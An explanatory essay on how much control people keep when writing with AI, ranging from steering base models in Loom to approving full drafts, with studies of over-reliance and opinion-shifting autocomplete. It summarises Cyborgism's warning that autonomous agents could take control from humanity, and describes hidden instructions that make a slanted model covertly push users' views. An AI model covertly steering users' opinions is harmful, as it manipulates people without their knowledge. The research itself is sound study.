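# Degrees of human control and authorship in AI-assisted writing and thinking

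## What is the difference between steering a text and approving one?

Some people who write or think with an AI system steer the text as it takes shape, choosing among possible continuations, cutting, rewriting and changing course every sentence or two. Others use draft-and-approve, letting the system produce a whole draft or answer and then accepting, editing or rejecting it. Either way, a person could have stopped the text from going out and may have put their name to it, but how much of the content came from that person can differ a great deal. Researchers who design writing tools study this question, as do philosophers and lawyers who ask when someone counts as an author. Engineers were asking a version of it about machines long before language models existed.

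### One page, written three ways

For example, a town council might want to know whether to charge for parking in the market square, which has always been free. An officer has to write a page of advice for the council and can use a language model.

The officer could steer the text. They type a heading and an opening sentence, and the system offers three continuations of a sentence or two. The officer picks one, cuts its last clause and asks for three more. Halfway down the page, all three continuations lean towards charging. The officer rejects them and types a sentence about a neighbouring town where shop takings fell in the first year of charges, and the next continuations turn towards a one-year trial. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (Arnold, 2025) explores revision tools that work this way, requiring the person to act throughout,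 whereas a chatbot limits the person and the system to taking turns. Arnold accepts that such tools produce plausible text less efficiently.

Or the officer could write the page alone and ask the system for comments. The officer learns from them that the second paragraph has no figures and that the page never mentions disabled drivers, and adds a figure and a sentence. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), which sorts writing tools by design strategy, describes systems that act as a coach or tutor in this way. It also describes systems that keep the writer's workspace separate from the AI's, so that the writer controls every change to the text.

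Finally, the officer could ask for one page on whether to charge. The system returns a finished page that recommends charging a pound an hour, with reasons. The officer reads it, corrects the name of a street and approves it.

The three pages differ in who chose the conclusion, the evidence and the words. On the steered page, the officer chose the conclusion by rejecting three passages and typing a different one. The evidence came from both the officer and the system, and the system wrote most of the words, though the officer read each sentence. The officer who wrote alone chose everything, except that a comment led to the inclusion of disabled drivers. On the approved page, the officer chose the question and accepted the system's answer, which supplied the conclusion, the evidence and nearly all the words.

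Whether an officer is steering a text or approving one depends more on what they do than on which software they use. An officer who accepts the top suggested continuation every time is approving a draft piece by piece. An officer who asks for a full draft, but tells the system to recommend a one-year trial and base the case on the neighbouring town's takings, is steering, because they chose the conclusion and the main evidence before the draft existed.

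### How a language model produces the page

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To produce text, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. It repeats this until the passage is complete. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

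P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose the officer has typed "The council should", and the model gives "introduce" a probability of 40 per cent, "keep" 25 per cent and "test" 10 per cent. Out of a hundred drafts, about forty would recommend introducing something, most likely charges, and about ten would recommend testing something. The rest of the page will tend to justify whichever word comes out, because every later word depends on it. A person who intervenes at that word therefore changes the whole page, unlike someone who polishes the last paragraph. Someone who receives a finished draft sees only one of the hundred possible pages.

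Three kinds of system use the same procedure but behave quite differently. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples, which yields a base model. A base model only continues text, so it might follow the officer's question with the minutes of a council meeting or an angry letter to the local paper. Further training, on selected examples and with rewards for outputs that people prefer, turns it into an assistant model, which answers requests in a consistent character. Many assistants now generate a chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer, so the draw that settles the conclusion may come before the first word of the page. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser and a memory, and software that lets it carry out a task of many steps without direction at each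 one. It could look up the parking records, select figures, write the page and file it.

Base models are well suited to steering because they continue a text in whatever voice and direction it already has. Cyborgism, the practice of steering them through branching continuations in tools such as Loom, relies on this. Assistants are well suited to writing drafts for a user to approve, though a patient user can steer one through conversation.

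### The range between the two

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is about people who operate underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance, often by supervising a machine that does part of the job on its own. It set out a scale of ten levels of automation, which *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) extended. The council page fits on this scale as follows.

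| Level | What the computer does | The council page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer writes alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The system lists every parking policy open to the town |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | It shows three continuations |
| 4 | Suggests one | It proposes a pound an hour |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It sends its page to the council once the officer agrees |
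| 6 | Leaves a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends the page at noon unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the page and copies in the officer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The officer learns of the page by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it | The officer may never learn of the page |
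| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The officer has no part in it |

Draft-and-approve is at level 5 of the scale, and picking among continuations is at level 3. These ratings make the two look closer than they are, because the scale rates each decision without counting how many there are. On a 400-word page written in 20-word passages, the steering officer chooses twenty times and the approving officer once. The scale also deals mainly with who has the final say, and much less with how person and machine work together, so it has no obvious place for a system that only comments on someone else's draft.

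Parasuraman and colleagues added a second dimension by separating four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can be automated to a different degree. For the council page, these functions are collecting parking counts and shop takings, working out what they imply, settling on a recommendation, and writing it up and sending it.

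An officer might take the counts from the town's records, have the system find the patterns in them, decide alone on a one-year trial and then let the system write the prose. The analysis and wording of that page are highly automated, but the decision hardly is. Another officer might write every word by hand from evidence that an agent collected. The second officer's decision may be less their own, even though the page looks more like their own work to a reader. If the agent never found the neighbouring town, the officer had no reason to think of a trial. Automating early steps limits what a person can decide later, even if they decide freely.

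Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For writing, Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025), in *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition*, describe a shift from planning, writing and reviewing to planning, delegating and reviewing. They start from Flower and Hayes's 1981 model, in which writers plan while they revise and revise while they write. Delegating the composition breaks that loop, because writers used to do much of their thinking while forming sentences. Yukita and colleagues propose a compromise for workplace writing. The system produces pieces of text short enough to take in at a glance. The person reorders them, adds instructions and regenerates the text, and asks for full prose only at the end. An officer who worked this way would compose few of the sentences but would decide the order and substance of the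 argument. Yukita and colleagues have not yet tested this design sketch on writers.

A more recent framework replaces the single scale with six separate ratings. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, proposes that authors disclose how they used AI in a document, a section or even a paragraph. The ratings for each cover the changes AI made to existing wording, how the text came into being, how thoroughly anyone reviewed it, why the author used AI, who directed the process, and whether anyone could reconstruct it afterwards. The control rating has five levels: C0 is fully human-controlled, C1 is AI under narrow constraints, C2 is guided interaction, C3 is AI producing most of the content while the human selects or approves, and C4 is a largely autonomous pipeline.

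Under this scheme, the steered council page is a C2 and the approved one is a C3. The framework rates review separately from control, so if the officer checks every line of the approved page, its review rating rises to E3 (full human review) but the page remains a C3. Purpose is also rated separately. The page the officer wrote alone counts as fully human-authored, but if the system's comments reshaped its argument, it gets the highest purpose rating, I4 (conceptual support). Xexéo produced the article that presents the scheme by guiding a long conversation with an AI system, and classes it as C2 with full human review.

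The ratings depend on how accurately authors judge their own work. Xexéo concedes that if people cannot reliably tell neighbouring levels apart, the scheme will look more rigorous than it is, and C2 and C3 are surely hard to tell apart. An officer who sent six rounds of corrections may sincerely report guided interaction even though the first draft had already settled the recommendation.

### Control, authority and reliance

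Xexéo's rating for control also covers decision authority, but the two are better treated separately. Control is the power to determine what the finished work says. The officer who changed the page's recommendation from charging to a trial had control. Decision authority is the right to decide whether a text or answer is used. The officer who could only sign the finished page or send it back had this authority but very little control, because rejecting a page keeps one recommendation from the council without putting another before it. A junior who drafts the page for a head of department has most of the control but no decision authority.

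A source has epistemic authority on a question when it is reliable enough there that others have reason to believe it over their own judgement. If the town's traffic engineer reports that the square holds 64 cars, the officer should prefer that figure to a guess. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system ever has this authority, and whether its verdict should then replace a person's own reasons (preemption) or be weighed with them. Looking authoritative is much easier than having this authority. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models imitate experts' citations, orderly structure and confident tone, and that readers can mistake this polish for reliability. For example, readers can't tell from the style of a page on parking revenue whether its figures come from the town's accounts or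 were made up.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, or to miss problems the system failed to flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the standard definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In an error of commission, a person follows the system when it is wrong. For example, the draft gives the square 90 spaces and the engineer's note on the officer's desk gives 64, but the officer leaves the 90. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the officer asks for a list of legal obstacles, gets an empty list, and does not notice that the town must consult residents before it charges.

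Over-reliance means following a system's output when it is wrong and one's own judgement or a check would have done better. Its causes include automation bias and deadlines. Ibrahim and colleagues insist that the term refers to behaviour, not a feeling, so an officer who distrusts the system but files its faulty page because a meeting starts in ten minutes has still over-relied on it.

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. The officer who keeps the draft's accurate revenue figure and strikes out its 90 spaces relies on it appropriately. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that agreement alone is not enough. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will score well while merely complying. They also found that researchers still measure appropriate reliance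 in several incompatible ways.

One careful method compares what a person thought before seeing the advice with what they decided afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes. Here they are for the question of whether the town must consult residents, where the right answer is yes.

| Officer's first answer | System's answer | Officer's final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
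| Yes | No | Yes | Correct self-reliance |
| Yes | No | No | Over-reliance |
| No | Yes | Yes | Correct AI reliance |
| No | Yes | No | Incorrect self-reliance |

This definition of over-reliance is narrower than the usual one because it counts only people whose first answer was right. An officer who opens a finished draft often has no first answer. If that officer lets a false statement about consultation stand, the table has no row for that case, but the usual, broader definition still covers it.

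A whole page is harder to score than the answer to a yes-or-no question. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. The council page might contain an accurate revenue figure, an invented survey of shopkeepers and a recommendation on which sensible councillors would disagree. The officer can check the figure and delete the survey. But there is no known correct recommendation to compare with, so measuring reliance cannot show whether the officer was right to accept this one. We can still ask whether the officer considered any alternatives.

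## How does a person steer a language model through a text?

Steering routinely shows the writer alternatives. The fullest account of how to do it is *Cyborgism*, an essay posted online in 2023 by two researchers who write as NicholasKees and janus. In their approach, the person sets the goals and chooses among varied continuations from a base model. They call the person and model together a cyborg because they want the model to extend the person's thinking while the person directs it.

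NicholasKees and janus wrote the essay to help speed up alignment research, not to advise writers in general. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Both authors thought the usual plan for speeding it up with language models was dangerous.

### The case against assistants, genies and oracles

OpenAI had recently published such a plan, in which language models would take over more and more of the research while people mostly oversaw the results. *Cyborgism* objects that base models are badly suited to this job. They do not pursue goals, and they lose coherence over long documents. They have no information about the present situation beyond the prompt, and their output varies wildly from one attempt to the next. Building a reliable research assistant requires fixing these flaws, but so does building an autonomous agent, a system that pursues its own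 goals with little human help. NicholasKees and janus expect such agents to take control of the future away from humanity by default, so they see work on assistants as a step in that direction.

They also think the reward would be brief. An assistant with these flaws is not much use, and by the time developers have fixed them, a dangerous agent is probably close.

NicholasKees and janus object to building a research assistant as a genie or an oracle instead of an agent, because building either one teaches developers how to build an agent. A genie carries out an order and then waits for the next one, while an oracle only answers questions. They take these categories from the blogger Scott Alexander. They argue that a genie needs every skill an agent needs and lacks only the longer-term ambitions. An oracle seems more modest, but a good one has to aim at correct answers, break questions into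 parts, keep track of long chains of reasoning and know current facts. They leave open whether a finished genie or oracle would be safe.

The essay's other complaint is that training a model to be an assistant narrows what it can write. NicholasKees and janus observe that ChatGPT plays a limited character that tends to answer a question the same sort of way each time and is reluctant to reason about unlikely hypotheticals. They would rather keep the base model as it is and treat its flaws as strengths. A model without goals will follow any line of thought, and one that forgets can come to a problem fresh. Erratic output is a serious problem for a company that has to worry about its public chatbot's worst answers, but much less of one for someone who can generate twenty answers and keep the best.

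This argument is less persuasive to readers who think developers can make agents safe, because they have little reason to avoid assistants. NicholasKees and janus also concede that it is hard to make a tool more useful without making it more like an agent. They compare it to a missile, whose designer can improve the shape and the sights. Beyond a certain point, though, the missile only becomes more accurate if it carries a computer that corrects its course, and the computer then does some of the aiming. Similarly, the officer with the parking page would like a system that remembers the council's budget and keeps to the point, but each such improvement gives the system a little more control over the text.

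### How Loom works

Loom is a program janus built for steering language models. In *Cyborgism*, janus describes starting in the summer of 2020 with AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that was then the only public way to use OpenAI's GPT-3. The stories soon turned to surrealism and horror. To preserve the good parts, janus retried, cut short or edited any continuation that spoiled them. Each retry took 15 seconds, and the game could not store alternatives. So janus wrote a web app that displayed up to a dozen continuations at once, and later Loom, which saves every continuation as a branch of a tree. The user can return to any point in the tree and start a new branch there.

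The officer could write the parking page in Loom like this:

1. The officer types a heading and the words "The council should", and asks the base model for five continuations of a sentence or two.
2. They read all five. Two recommend charges, one makes the first hour free, one turns into a speech by an angry shopkeeper, and one repeats the heading.
3. They select the one with the free first hour. The other four stay in the tree in case the officer wants them later.
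4. They change a few words. They cut the last clause and type "but only on market days, because", leaving the model to finish the sentence.
5. They ask for new continuations from there, and choose again within about a paragraph. If none is any good, they ask for more or return to an earlier branch.

janus calls this "manual iterative rejection sampling". In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing items at random and keeping only those that pass a test. Here the test is the person's judgement. Suppose the model produces a passage x with probability P(x), and the person would keep it with probability a(x). The passages that survive then have the probabilities

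P(x | kept) = P(x) a(x) / Σ P(y) a(y)

where the sum runs over every passage y that the model could produce. Each passage the person keeps also becomes part of the prompt for the next one.

The number of continuations a person needs depends on how rare the good ones are. If a proportion p of continuations are good enough, the chance of finding at least one good continuation among N is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When one in ten is good enough, five continuations give a 41 per cent chance, and a hundred make success almost certain. When one in a hundred is good enough, five give a 5 per cent chance and a hundred give 63 per cent.

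This fits the way janus works, which is to keep generating until something is good enough. In *Cyborgism*, janus reports often needing fewer than five continuations, but sometimes upwards of a hundred. The largest of janus's trees runs to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch to about 300, so even the longest text in the tree leaves out 97 per cent of what the model wrote. janus types very little, often just half a sentence or a single word, and does most of the steering by choosing. (A later section measures how much a person adds this way, in selection bits.)

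Under the formula, choosing can make a passage more likely only if the model would produce it at least occasionally. If P(x) is close to zero, the person could read many continuations without seeing x, and would do better to type it, as the officer did with the neighbouring town's shop takings.

janus used Loom to explore ideas more than to produce finished documents. One technique was to put a research idea into a story or an instruction manual and see where the model took it. Another was to generate imaginary comments on a draft from other researchers. But janus admits that GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because it was too weak. The benefits were mostly indirect. Hours of use a day taught janus how language models behave, and janus was writing about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before answering, two years before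 it became widely known. The intensive use lasted only about six months. As evidence that steering produces better work, this is one enthusiast's testimony, and the essay itself describes much of its evidence as anecdotal.

### Is the person the only one steering?

*Cyborgism* argues that the person in a cyborg is in control because "the human is the only one steering". On this view, a base model only predicts how a text will continue, and never makes a less accurate prediction to bring about some result. NicholasKees and janus compare using one to rolling a ball over uneven ground. The ball follows the slope, and the further it rolls, the harder it is to predict where it will end up. An assistant or agent, however, may have its own preferences, which affect the path in ways its user cannot see.

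One otherwise enthusiastic reader commented that the claim captures something important but is false if stated without conditions. The model also steers within each continuation. It writes a whole passage between human choices, and that passage may contain characters who seem to pursue their own goals. The reader asked how serious such exceptions are and whether they will grow as models improve.

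I think the objection is right about the literal claim.

The officer who picks the free first hour may also get, in the same sentence, a claim that shopkeepers will welcome it. The officer chose the sentence as a whole, but the model generated everything in it. A base model can influence the text this way without having wishes of its own, because it produces some continuations more often than others.

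janus's own story is a good example. At one point janus had a character in a story ask about something called the "Loom Space", and in one branch the model produced an operating manual for an imaginary device called the Loom of Time. The manual put into words an idea that janus had been struggling to express, and janus later built the real Loom. janus felt able to steer the text anywhere without writing a word, but could control only so much at once, and had neither chosen nor expected a manual. Shorter continuations would leave less to the model, at the cost of more reading and more decisions.

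NicholasKees and janus worry that people will record a person's choices and automate them. Loom records the text so far, the options and the person's pick at every choice, and a developer could use these records to train a model to choose instead. They warn that this will always be tempting, because it saves effort and lets the work grow. Yet the essay's longer-term plans include adapting models with data from cyborgs at work, and janus wants better tools for collecting that data. Careful steering therefore produces good data for training a model to replace the person, and the essay offers little protection against this beyond vigilance.

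### What writers do with suggestions they ask for

Most experiments on writing tools have used something simpler than Loom. *CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) recorded 63 people writing 830 stories and 615 essays with GPT-3. Writers could press the tab key to see five suggestions, then pick one or keep typing. The texts averaged 418 words. Writers asked for suggestions about 12 times per text and accepted one 72 per cent of the time, but they typed 73 per cent of the final words themselves.

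After each session, the writers rated how much the text felt like their own. The ratings correlated only modestly (0.3) with the share of the text they had typed, which accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation. The correlation with the amount of editing was even weaker (0.1), although Lee and colleagues measured editing crudely, by counting deletions and cursor movements. They also stress that these correlations don't establish cause. People who cared little about a topic, for example, might have typed less and felt less ownership for that reason alone.

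A person who steers as janus does, making many choices but typing almost nothing, might therefore have a lot of control and still feel little ownership. CoAuthor cannot show whether this is true, because its writers typed most of their own text.

The model also influenced what writers wrote themselves. In the stories, 13 per cent of accepted suggestions introduced a new name, such as that of a person or place, and writers later reused 20 per cent of those names. One writer accepted a sentence mentioning a "Dr. John" and then built a plot around him. Lee and colleagues point out that counting names misses any new idea that does not come with one.

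Writers used the same tool very differently, and their use varied more between writers than between topics. Some took turns with the model almost constantly, while others hardly used it. In Stanford HAI's *Meet CoAuthor, an Experiment in Human-AI Collaborative Writing* (2022), Lee says collaborations seemed to work best when writers used their own creative sense to decide what to keep.

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) advises designers to limit each suggestion to about a sentence, because longer ones risk moving the user "from writing to approving". Short suggestions still reduced writers' sense of ownership, but did not eliminate it. But people who want a lot of help have to keep asking for it.

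### Suggestions that favour one side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested whether suggestions change what people believe, which CoAuthor did not test. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from a version of GPT-3 with hidden instructions to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the writer stopped typing, and the writer could accept it word by word, ask for another or ignore it.

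People with the favourable model were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical model were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a later survey, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The shifts in opinion were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable model and 0.19 for the critical one, but they came from writing a single post.

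Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the model. The effect on the posts was larger among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it persisted among those who took four to six minutes. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those whose own views opposed it, only 30 per cent said the suggestions were unbalanced.

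To find out how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written with a similar tool, playing back each session so the writer could explain every decision. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Many writers had begun to ask whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they themselves thought. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another read the suggestions in full for the first few sentences, then began to accept them without reading to the end. Even rejected suggestions influenced some people, who went on to argue against points they might not otherwise have raised.

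These writers felt in control because they could always reject or change the text. Participants in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) similarly said they felt in control because they could choose whether to accept suggestions and could ask for them whenever they wanted. But being able to reject text is only part of control. Bhat and colleagues wrote that the writers "could not choose which AI ideas they saw".

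### Did warnings help?

The 2023 experiment did not ask people for their views beforehand, so it could compare groups but could not show how any one person's views changed. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several researchers from the earlier study, addressed this weakness in two further experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*.

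The first experiment, reported in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), involved 1,485 people writing about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, and some saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone cannot fully explain the shift. Opinions moved even among the roughly 30 per cent of people who accepted none of the suggested words.

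The researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the second experiment. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with slanted suggestions from GPT-4. Their views moved towards the positions the suggestions favoured, while the control group's did not. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote, or telling others straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports.

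Warnings do sometimes work. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a language model argued against people's misconceptions. Without a warning, their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When people were first warned that the model was biased against their political side, it fell by 0.86 or 0.93 points, depending on the strength of the warning, making the model 28 or 23 per cent less persuasive. Warnings may have worked here because people expect to defend themselves against someone else's argument, but not against a sentence in their own essay. The two studies differed in too many other ways to confirm this.

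It is also unclear how long the shifts last or what causes them. Williams-Ceci, quoted by Dolan, suggests that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or recall one side's arguments more easily.

### What this means for steering

None of these experiments tested steering as janus practises it. The tools differed in several ways that matter.

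| Tool | Options shown | When they appear | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loom | Often fewer than 5, sometimes over 100 | On request | Whatever the base model has |
| Lee and colleagues | 5 | On request | None added |
| Jakesch and colleagues | 1 at a time | When the writer pauses | Added by the researchers |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | 1 at a time | As the writer types | Added by the researchers |

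A person who sees only one suggestion has to decide whether it is good enough, and the 2026 interviews suggest that people's standards for this are low. Seeing five makes the person compare them, and they may notice that the suggestions conflict. In the comments on *Cyborgism*, janus says that seeing several continuations at once makes each one look arbitrary, which weakens its emotional pull, though some still have an effect.

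Asking for more suggestions could also expose a model's slant. Jakesch and colleagues found that 86 per cent of the full sentences their model suggested supported the intended side. If suggestions were independent, a writer who asked for five would have a 53 per cent chance (1 − 0.86⁵) of seeing at least one that did not support that side, but would still have to notice it and want to use it.

Jakesch and colleagues also made the slanted model unusually hard to steer. In early trials, it followed writers who argued strongly for the other side. To prevent this, the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. A company could do the same, and the person writing would have no easy way to tell.

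However, rejecting a model's suggestions may not protect a writer from their influence. Opinions shifted even among writers who accepted nothing, and a Loom user reads many passages that they go on to reject. The effects of those passages may cancel out if they point in different directions, but if they share a slant, the user is exposed to more of it and feels more strongly that they chose freely. The officer who picks the best of five arguments for charging is choosing only among arguments for a conclusion already set by the model's output. An experiment could test this by giving some writers one slanted suggestion at a time and others five from the same model.

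Naaman told Science News that he writes down his thoughts before he turns to AI, so that he knows the original idea is his. This would also suit Loom, since an officer who has already written "one-year trial" on a notepad will notice when every branch leads to charges.

### Steering assistants and agents

Since 2023, developers have gone against the advice in *Cyborgism* by training models to pursue goals, follow long tasks and look up current facts. Most people now use assistants or agents. The essay's list of flaws describes base models of the GPT-3 era, and the hope it expressed of getting a lot of research done before capable agents arrived is largely out of date. People can still use the technique, which does not depend on that hope, but it works differently with an assistant.

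An assistant's answers to the same request tend to resemble one another, so choosing among them gives a person less control. If a base model would recommend a one-year trial in 10 per cent of drafts and an assistant in 1 per cent, the officer's chance of seeing that recommendation in five attempts is 41 per cent with the base model and 5 per cent with the assistant. An assistant will usually recommend a trial if the officer asks for one, though, so instructions are the quicker way to steer for someone who knows what they want. The similarity of an assistant's answers most affects people who don't know yet, because they benefit more from choosing among varied continuations.

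Users can get some of this control back. The officer can ask an assistant for five openings that reach different conclusions, limit each to two sentences, edit the best one and ask for five ways to continue. This is close to Loom, except that the assistant selects which disagreements to show. With an agent, the officer can ask for several plans before it starts work, and choose again once it has collected the evidence. Between those two choices, the agent may take dozens of steps, whereas janus would have intervened within a paragraph.

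Steering also takes time. One reader of *Cyborgism* objected on the basis of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. If the officer spends half their time reading and choosing, even a model that writes instantly can only double their speed. The reader expected agents to win for this reason, and doubted that steering would speed up research by as much as 50 per cent. A reply in the same discussion accepted that agents would eventually outcompete people who steer, but argued for keeping people involved for as long as possible.

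In *Reactive Writers*, people who wrote with suggestions took about 31 per cent of their text from the model but finished only 7.5 per cent sooner, partly because they spent so long reading its suggestions. For one page of advice to a council, the extra reading time may not matter much. Someone with forty such pages to produce by Friday will probably steer the recommendations and leave most of the sentences to the system.

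## What does a person control when the system writes the draft?

Suppose an officer with forty pages due by Friday has an AI system draft each page, then reads it, corrects it and sends it on. For one page, the officer types "Write one page advising the council on whether to charge for parking in the market square", and the draft recommends charging a pound an hour.

| Step | What the officer decides | What the system settles |
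|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The topic, the length and the reader | Nothing yet, but it will fill in whatever the officer left out |
| Draft | Nothing | The page treats parking as a question of income, puts the objections near the end, gives shopkeepers half a sentence and never mentions a trial |
| Reading | Which sentences to check, and how closely | Which claims there are to check |
| Edits | Which words, figures and sentences to change | Everything the officer leaves alone |
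| Acceptance | Whether the page goes to the council | Which page is on offer |

The officer acts at four of the five steps, but the system produces most of the page's content at the other one. How much the system decides there depends on the instruction, which narrows the range of pages it is likely to produce. These sixteen words narrow that range only a little, since they fit a page about income, trade or fairness to people who live nearby. An instruction that lists the options to compare and the facts to use leaves the system much less to decide.

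The officer can judge what the draft contains more easily than what it lacks. A wrong figure is on the page to be checked, but the officer will notice a missing option, such as a trial, only if they had already thought of it. Too little emphasis is also easy to miss. "Some shopkeepers may have concerns" is true, so it needs no correction, though an officer who had talked to the shopkeepers might have given them a paragraph.

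Edits tend to be local. The officer can correct a street name, replace a figure and cut a paragraph without changing the page's main argument, that the town should charge because it needs the money. To change that argument, the officer has to rewrite the page or send the system a new instruction, and both use up some of the time the draft saved.

### The case for letting the system go first

Having the system write the draft saves time, since the officer can read a 400-word page in two minutes but might need an hour or two to write one. A full draft also lets the officer check whether the whole argument holds together, while someone who steers sees only a sentence or two at a time and can drift from the point. And some people find out what they think by disagreeing with someone else's version.

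In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues at Harvard and elsewhere ran an experiment with consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). On 18 realistic tasks, consultants who used GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced better results, according to the abstract quoted by NAB Amplify. The weakest performers gained the most, VentureBeat reports.

For one task in the same study, consultants had to analyse business data and recommend a strategy. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer, according to the investor Tunguz. Models have improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence about today's systems. But a system's draft can still improve the work on one task and damage it on another that looks much the same.

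The gains among weaker performers matter for people who know what they want to say but struggle to write it, perhaps because they have dyslexia or are writing in a second language. An officer like this might write a page that the council misunderstands, or put off writing it. If they can tell by reading whether a draft says what they mean, draft-and-approve may give them more control over what reaches the council than writing the page themselves would.

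Users report large benefits. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 regular users of its Claude models for the June edition of its Economic Index. Of these, 86 per cent said AI made them faster, 82 per cent said it widened the scope of their work and 69 per cent said it improved the quality. These are self-reported estimates, and people who saw no benefit are less likely to have become regular users.

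### How much do people change a draft?

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) measured how people edit a draft when money depends on the result. They had GPT-4o write new abstracts for 45 computer science papers published in 2024. They recruited 300 people with computer science backgrounds to edit three abstracts each for an imaginary conference, and analysed the work of the 297 who gave usable responses. Some participants received the AI-written abstracts and others the published, human-written ones. The researchers told about half of each group which kind they had.

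Each editor earned $15, plus another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of their abstracts, picked at random. The software recorded every keystroke and disabled copying to stop editors from giving the job to a chatbot.

Hazra and colleagues measured editing by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Turning "charge" into "change" takes one substitution.

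| Abstract | Did the editor know the source? | Average edit distance | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

Editors who did not know the source changed the AI-written abstracts less, by an estimated 63 characters. People with doctorates, however, changed them more. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experience of academic writing helps people notice the oddities of AI prose, while less experienced editors mistake its fluency for quality. Editors rated the AI-written abstracts as more readable (73 out of 100, against 68), and they changed an abstract less when they found it more readable.

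Knowing that a person had written the abstract led editors to change less. They also changed AI-written abstracts slightly less when they knew the source, but this smaller drop could be due to chance. The acceptance rate for AI-written abstracts rose from 70.6 to 77.3 per cent when editors knew the source, which could also be due to chance (p = 0.081). If the rise is real, more editing can't explain it, but the editors may have chosen their changes better.

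These results are encouraging about quality, since reviewers who did not know the source accepted lightly edited AI drafts about as often as edited human ones. They are weaker evidence about control, because the editors had not done the research and so had no message of their own for the abstract to distort. Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much a change affects meaning. Adding "not" to the parking page's recommendation reverses it but adds only four characters, including the space.

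### Essays that took no side

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, a question on which they could have opinions. Of the 100, 45 wrote alone and 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. In the second group, 28 people used it lightly, mostly for information or advice. The other 27 had it generate much of their text, which is close to draft-and-approve.

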